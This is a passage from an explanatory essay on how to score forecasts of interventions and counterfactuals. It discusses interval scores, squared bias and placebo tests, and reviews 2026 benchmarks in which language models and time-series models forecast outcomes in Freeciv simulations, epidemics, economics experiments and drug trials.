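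Calculating an interval score requires the interval's endpoints, which lie inside the bins. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to outcomes from 0 to 10, 60% to 10–20 and 35% to 20–30. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, the 80% interval runs from about 10.8 to 27.1. Bias is better calculated from the mean of the binned distribution than from the most likely outcome, because the two can differ even when the forecast distribution is correct.

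Averaging each member's first and final forecasts improved the team answers more than any of nine other weighting schemes. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about the factual outcome made the answers worse. The difference was tiny, but it is a reason to score counterfactual forecasts directly rather than assume that people who understand what happened also know what would have happened.

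### Branching a saved game

Lee and colleagues' ForecastBench-Sim, released in June 2026, uses the strategy game Freeciv, in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight. The forecaster gets a written report on the game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of tables and event histories, plus a set of maps. The questions concern seven later turns, from 90 to 270. Some ask for the probability of an event and others for a number, such as the gold in a civilisation's treasury.

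For a causal question, the software copies the saved game, changes one thing, and plays the copy forward. The two interventions so far are switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Each model made one forecast without being told of the change and another after being told. Under both interventions, the second forecast scored better on average against the changed world for all nine models in the main comparison.

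The improvement shows that the models adjusted in the right direction, but not that they adjusted by the right amount. A forecaster who moved a tenth of the way towards the truth would also have improved. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, coded 1 or 0) was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to the intervention itself and not just to conditional wording. But 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues describe the intervention tests as demonstrations, and the study is too small to rank forecasters on causal questions.

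For numerical questions, forecasters give the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles, and the benchmark computes the CRPS from these five numbers. They include the median and the endpoints of a 50% and an 80% interval, so a researcher could calculate interval scores without collecting more forecasts. They don't include a mean, so the researcher would have to measure bias from the median, which is risky when outcomes are skewed.

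Treasuries are probably skewed, since a civilisation can collapse and lose everything. Lee and colleagues cite a companion analysis in which about half of treasury outcomes at turns 240 and 270 fell below the stated 10% quantile. The 80% intervals so contained at most about half of these outcomes, and lowering the bottom of each interval by 1 gold would have improved the average interval score by about 4.

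Squared bias could be zero despite this failure. Suppose half the treasuries end at 0 and half at 1,000, and a forecaster always predicts 500 with an 80% interval from 200 to 1,000. The errors average zero, but the interval's average score is 800 + 10 × 100 = 1,800, whereas an interval from 0 to 1,000 would score 1,000.

People also found the questions hard. In a pilot with ten participants and 24 questions, the group's average forecast had a CRPS of 0.154 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 0.152 for spreading probability evenly over the answer bins.

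### What reruns with different seeds would add

Playing a saved game forward once gives one outcome, which depends partly on luck. As future work, Lee and colleagues propose replaying the same starting position many times with different random seeds and comparing a forecast probability with how often the event occurs. The reruns would also let researchers measure squared bias for numerical forecasts.

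Suppose that after the gift of 500 gold, the treasury at turn 240 would average 700 over all possible continuations, with a standard deviation of 400. A forecaster predicts 800, which is 100 too high. If the researcher compared the forecast with a single continuation, the measured error could easily be −300 or +500. The average of 100 continuations has a standard error of 40, and the average of 1,600 has a standard error of 10, small enough to show the error of 100 clearly. To judge a forecast of the gift's effect, the researcher would also need continuations without the gift. With 1,600 of each, the standard error of the difference is 14.

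This gives the error in one game with the effect of luck removed, and the errors from many games give the pooled squared bias. The forecaster has seen only one report on each game, so a single game's error doesn't separate bias from variance. To separate them, the researcher could write several reports on the same saved position, each leaving out different details, and collect a new forecast for each report. The average error over those reports is the bias for that game.

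Reruns would also improve the assessment of intervals. The share of continuations that fall inside an interval is its coverage for that game. Reruns also supply the true 10% and 90% quantiles, so an evaluator can compare the forecast interval's average score over the continuations with the average score of those quantiles. The difference is the part of the score that a better forecaster could have avoided.

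### Which time series benchmarks score intervals

Four other studies from 2026 test predictions of how a time series responds to an intervention. The true response is available in all four, at least in their simulated parts, but they use it differently.

| Study | Main point measures | Treatment of intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Ashok and colleagues (WhatIf-Bench) | Absolute error of the median | Quantile loss at nine levels |
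| Thumm and colleagues (DoTime) | RMSE, share of effects with the right sign | None |
| Mu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Prediction in Epidemic Time Series with Time-Varying Interventions* | RMSE of outcomes and of effects | Coverage, but no width |
| Bai | Average error in the effect, from median forecasts | None |

None of them reports squared bias under that name, although Bai's measure is close to it.

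WhatIf-Bench uses nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, which form a median and four intervals. The average quantile loss is therefore the weighted interval score, apart from scaling. Ashok and colleagues report it as skill, the percentage reduction in loss compared with repeating the last observed value. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 72.5%, and the best specialised forecasting model, t0-gamma, had 64.5%.

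The language models gave only a median, because asking them for many quantiles produced answers that were too long or badly formatted. Their skill is therefore the same under quantile loss and absolute error. The specialised models gained 6 to 10 percentage points from including uncertainty in their forecasts, and t0-gamma's skill on absolute error alone was 58.4%. Claude leads a probabilistic ranking with medians alone, so we can't tell from these results whether its intervals would have been good.

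This matters most for interventions unlike those in the history. Claude's skill was 84.8% when the future event repeated a past one, 50.3% when it pushed the control variables beyond the range already seen, and 19% when it pushed five variables beyond that range at once. Some tasks include many variables and only one or two past events, so the history may not determine the answer. Ashok and colleagues say that a reliable forecaster should respond to such tasks with calibrated uncertainty, which a median can't express.

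The skill score also doesn't show the direction of errors. A model that always responds too weakly to new values can have the same skill as one that responds too weakly and too strongly equally often. Because the simulated effects are known exactly, the average signed error for each kind of event would distinguish the two models.

Squared error barely separates the methods on DoTime. On its set of eight causal structures, the best baseline had a mean squared error equal to 75% of the outcome's variance, and others did worse than predicting the mean. One reason is that most of the data sets draw new noise for the intervention branch, which adds error that no method can avoid. Thumm and colleagues therefore emphasise whether a method gets the sign of the effect right. Their network had an RMSE of 0.67 whether or not it was trained with interventions, but it got the sign right 66% of the time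 with them and 57% without. Predicting the earlier average of the series got the sign right 67% of the time. DoTime's *Leaderboard* adds absolute error and the share of variance explained, but again has no measure for intervals.

A test on a real wind tunnel shows what squared bias would add. The network, trained only on synthetic series, had to predict a fan's speed after the fan's power changed suddenly. Its RMSE was 661, about half that of repeating the last value. The level it predicted averaged 1,530 across trials, with a standard deviation of 28, while the true level averaged 1,728, with a standard deviation of 63. The predicted and true levels were uncorrelated, so the mean squared error of the predicted level is 198² + 28² + 63², or about 44,000. Squared bias accounts for 89% of it. Adding 198 to every prediction would cut the typical error in the level from 210 to 69.

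**The epidemic benchmark.** Mu and colleagues simulated COVID-19 in 158 US counties. They matched the artificial populations to census data and fitted the infection rates to recorded cases. They then reversed the school or workplace policy on every day of a 168-day period and ran the epidemic again. The table shows four of the methods they tested on workplace policy. They normalised outcomes and effects before scoring.

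| Method | Outcome RMSE | Effect RMSE | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner | 0.74 | 1.00 | No intervals |
| TE-CDE | 1.95 | 0.56 | No intervals |
| MS-Diffusion | 1.22 | 0.64 | 35% |
| MS-VAE | 2.14 | 0.67 | 54% |

The method with the best outcome forecasts had the worst effect forecasts of the four. If the errors with and without the policy were equally large and unrelated, the effect RMSE would be √2 times the outcome RMSE. That would give 1.05 for the S-learner, close to its actual effect RMSE, and 2.76 for TE-CDE, five times its actual effect RMSE. Assuming both measures are on the same scale, TE-CDE must make nearly the same error with and without the policy, so most of the error cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the other. A method can therefore have a large squared bias for outcomes and a small one for effects, and researchers should state which they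 measured.

Coverage is far too low for both methods that produce intervals, though MS-VAE's is higher. An interval score might reverse the order. If the errors were normal and each method used intervals of constant width around an unbiased forecast, the coverage and RMSE would imply 95% interval scores of about 22 for MS-Diffusion and 26 for MS-VAE, because MS-VAE's misses would be larger. With the same errors and correctly sized intervals, the scores would be about 6 and 10. These figures are rough because epidemic case counts are unlikely to have normal errors, but the paper doesn't give the interval widths needed to calculate better ones.

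The simulator was also much worse at matching irregular epidemics with several waves. Mu and colleagues kept only counties where the simulated epidemic matched the recorded one, so these counties may be easier to forecast than a typical one.

Bai preregistered the audit, fixing the criteria for judging the models before running any of them. One test set the true effect to zero while a common cause drove both the control and the outcome. The four models' average effect estimates still ranged from 0.44 to 0.72, on a scale where the effect in the main tests was 1. Because the true effect is zero, these averages are the bias, and the pooled squared bias is between 0.19 and 0.52. When the control varied independently of the common cause, the same models correctly estimated an effect of zero.

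Bai used only median forecasts, although two of the audited models, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, also output quantiles. Those quantiles alone would not have been enough to score intervals for effects, because the right width for an effect interval also depends on how the outcomes under the two plans are related.

### Randomised experiments as the truth

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked six language models to forecast the results of real experiments, using the plans that economists had registered before running them. The results first appeared in 2026, after each model's reported knowledge cutoff. Vivalt extracted 14,103 possible questions from 39 papers, but most had no matching result. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

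The models forecast the mean and several quantiles of each reported effect, which Vivalt converted to standard deviations of the outcome. The next table covers papers released from May 2026 onward, the only ones late enough to test GPT-6 Astra. Every paper has equal weight. The last two columns cover the 538 questions with a known standard error, and the final column subtracts the sampling variance of the study's own estimate.

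| Forecaster | MSE, all 862 questions | MSE, 538 questions | MSE, 538 questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0236 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0239 | 0.0148 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0240 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0253 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0251 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0336 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0414 | 0.0323 |
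| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0474 | 0.0383 |

In Vivalt's summary, the MSE falls from 0.021 to 0.015 after the correction, but those two figures come from different sets of questions. On the same questions, it falls from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so sampling noise in the experiments accounts for 39% of GPT-6 Astra's apparent squared error. The correction also makes the models look better relative to the simple benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's MSE falls from 57% to 45% of the MSE from predicting the average of the other papers.

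The order of the top five models means little, because leaving out one paper at a time moves GPT-6 Astra's uncorrected MSE between 0.018 and 0.022, a wider range than the gaps between those models' scores. A few papers with large errors dominate the averages, and GPT-6 Astra's median absolute error is only 0.053 standard deviations.

Some results may have leaked into the training data despite the cutoffs. Vivalt checked for this by removing the most accurately forecast papers, up to about half the sample, and each model still beat the average of the other papers. However, the registered plans were unusually detailed, so the results may not carry over to a programme described in a paragraph.

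The corrected MSE combines squared bias and variance, and the study doesn't separate them. When Vivalt repeated the same requests, GPT-6 Astra's answers changed by only 0.011 standard deviations on average, so randomness in its answers explains very little of the error. This test doesn't show how the forecasts would vary with different evidence. A pooled bias would be easier to calculate, because Vivalt has already coded each outcome for one of the graphs so that higher is better. The average signed error on that scale would show whether the models are too optimistic about programmes in general.

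For five of the six models, between 74.7% and 82.9% of results fell inside the 80% intervals, and Vivalt couldn't reject the hypothesis that their true coverage is 80%. GPT-5.1's intervals contained 65.3%, which is clearly too few. Questions with wider intervals also tended to have larger errors, so interval width gives some indication of which effects are hard for the models to predict.

Someone who gave the same interval for every question, from the 10% to the 90% quantile of effects in other papers, would also have coverage of about 80%. The link between interval width and error suggests that the models do better than this, and an interval score would show by how much.

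The score would also reflect the size of misses, which seems important when a few papers account for much of the error. Vivalt's replication package includes the models' responses, so anyone could calculate the score without collecting new forecasts.

Some of that score would be unavoidable, because the models were forecasting estimates that contain sampling noise. The average sampling variance in the table is 0.0091, or a standard error of about 0.095. If all the standard errors were equal, a forecaster who knew every true effect would still average an 80% interval score of about 0.33.

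### When the drug's name is hidden

In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) tested models on 878 comparisons from 655 drug trials with results posted in 2023 or later. Each model forecast the difference in response rates between the treatment and comparison groups, once from the full trial description and once with everything that identified the treatment removed. Claude Sonnet 5's squared error was 57% lower than that of a constant forecast with the full description and 46% lower without the treatment. Including the treatment therefore reduced its squared error by only 20% relative to its forecasts without it. A conventional model trained on earlier trials did slightly worse with the treatment included than without it.

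A low MSE for treatment effects is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands the treatment, because much of the accuracy comes from knowing the disease, the patients and how the trial measures success. But a model can often guess the type of drug from the rest of the description, so the 20% understates what knowledge of the treatment contributes.

Sonnet's 90% intervals had an average width of 23 percentage points and contained 70% of results. With the drug hidden, they contained 69%. The conventional model's intervals, set by a conformal method, contained 87% of results in the later trials. Their average width was 60 percentage points when Koyun tested them on trials from the same period as the training data.

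These figures don't determine which model's intervals are better, but an interval score for each model would have. If the conventional model's intervals were also 0.60 wide in the later trials, Sonnet's were 0.37 narrower. The score adds 20 times the distance of each miss, so Sonnet's intervals would score better unless their average miss, counting hits as zero, was at least 0.0185 larger. Sonnet missed in 30% of cases and the conventional model in about 13%. If a typical miss were equally large for both, Sonnet would score better when that distance was below about 11 percentage points and worse when it was above.

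### Placebo tests

Researchers can also test forecasts on periods or places without any intervention, where the true effect is zero. They can score the intervals against real outcomes and use the average estimated effect as a direct estimate of the bias.

Prasanna, Grecov and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Global Probabilistic Forecasting*, predicted how much electricity Australian states and European countries would have used without COVID-19 lockdowns. The distribution of demand mattered because the lockdowns often reduced demand more in its troughs than at its peaks and left the mean almost unchanged. They judged the method by its forecasts for regions that had no lockdown, but they describe having only one control unit. Hourly data give thousands of forecasts for such a region, but an unusual season or a local recession would affect them all, so they are far from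 independent.

Failing a placebo test is good evidence of a problem, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are sound, partly because something else may change at the same time as the intervention. Suppose a ministry's enrolment forecasts had no bias in earlier years and errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The forecasts pass their placebo tests, and their 80% intervals have an average score of 7.0. The ministry then introduces a grant in the same month that a new bus line opens, and the bus line raises enrolment by 3 points, which no test on earlier periods could have revealed. Forecasts of enrolment without the grant are now 3 points too low, so the estimated effect of the grant is 3 points too high, and the expected interval score rises to 15.5.

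Another reason is that an ordinary placebo test doesn't measure the response to an intervention. In Bai's audit, the version of TimesFM-2.5 that ignores control variables estimated every effect as zero. It would pass any placebo test of its estimated effects, but whenever there was an effect, its error was the full size of that effect. Accurate forecasts of outcomes don't guarantee accurate estimates of effects either. When Bai tested Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 on DoTime's data, they predicted the level of the outcome better than any other method without access to the truth. However, they got the direction of the effect right in 68% and 67% of cases, compared with 77% for a simple regression that didn't adjust for confounding.

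Bai's models passed a placebo test, in which the true effect was zero, when the control varied independently, but failed when it shared a cause with the outcome. A test in a quiet period resembles the first case, while real policy is closer to the second, because a ministry has reasons for giving grants to particular families. DoTime includes a similar test, in which a confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome but the treatment has no effect. Outside a simulator, researchers can use an outcome that the intervention could not have affected, such as enrolment in the years before the grant or among children too old to receive it. The bias for that outcome will resemble the bias for the main one only if the same confounders affect both.

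Koyun found a version that works for forecasts made in advance. He replaced each drug in the trial description with an unrelated one, such as an allergy drug in trials for heart and metabolic disease, so the true effect should be close to zero. In placebo-controlled trials, the predicted effects shrank by about 7 percentage points on average, so the model uses the drug's identity. Any predicted benefit remaining for the unrelated drug is a sign of bias, perhaps because the model has learned that new treatments in published trials usually work.

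### Questions that never resolve

Some causal questions have no usable answer to score forecasts against. If a ministry rejects a programme, nobody will see what it would have done, and no simulator or earlier experiment may be close enough to help. Anyone who has to choose a forecaster now also can't wait to observe effects that are several decades away.

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts when the true answer is unavailable. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate with each other, asks each person to predict the other group's median answer, and scores them on how close they get. If the other group is trying hard to work out the truth, the best way to predict its answer should be to work out the truth too.

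The scores measure agreement between the groups, so they can't detect a bias that both share. Suppose both see the 22-point gap in enrolment between grant recipients and other families, and neither corrects properly for distance to school. One group's median estimate of the grant's effect is 20 points and the other's is 21. Scored against each other, the forecasts have an apparent squared bias of 1. The true effect is 4 points, so their actual squared biases are 256 and 289.

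Reciprocal scoring also distorts intervals if the organiser applies the interval score directly. An adviser may believe the effect has an 80% chance of being between 1 and 7 points but be fairly sure that the other group's median will lie between 3.5 and 4.5. The narrow interval gets the better expected score when the other group's median stands in for the truth. If it were scored against the effect itself, its expected score under the adviser's own beliefs would be 15.1, worse than the 8.2 for the interval from 1 to 7. The organiser can avoid this by asking each person to predict the other group's median lower end and median upper end as separate numbers. The forecasts then describe how uncertain the other group is about the effect rather than how predictable its median is.

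Forecasters might also settle on an obvious answer, such as zero or the last published estimate, because they expect others to do the same. One defence is to mix in questions that will resolve, without revealing which ones, and score those against the actual results. A simulator would allow a stronger check. Two groups could predict each other's answers about an intervention in a saved game. The organiser could then run the game forward from that save many times with the intervention applied, and measure how far the groups' shared answer was from the average outcome.
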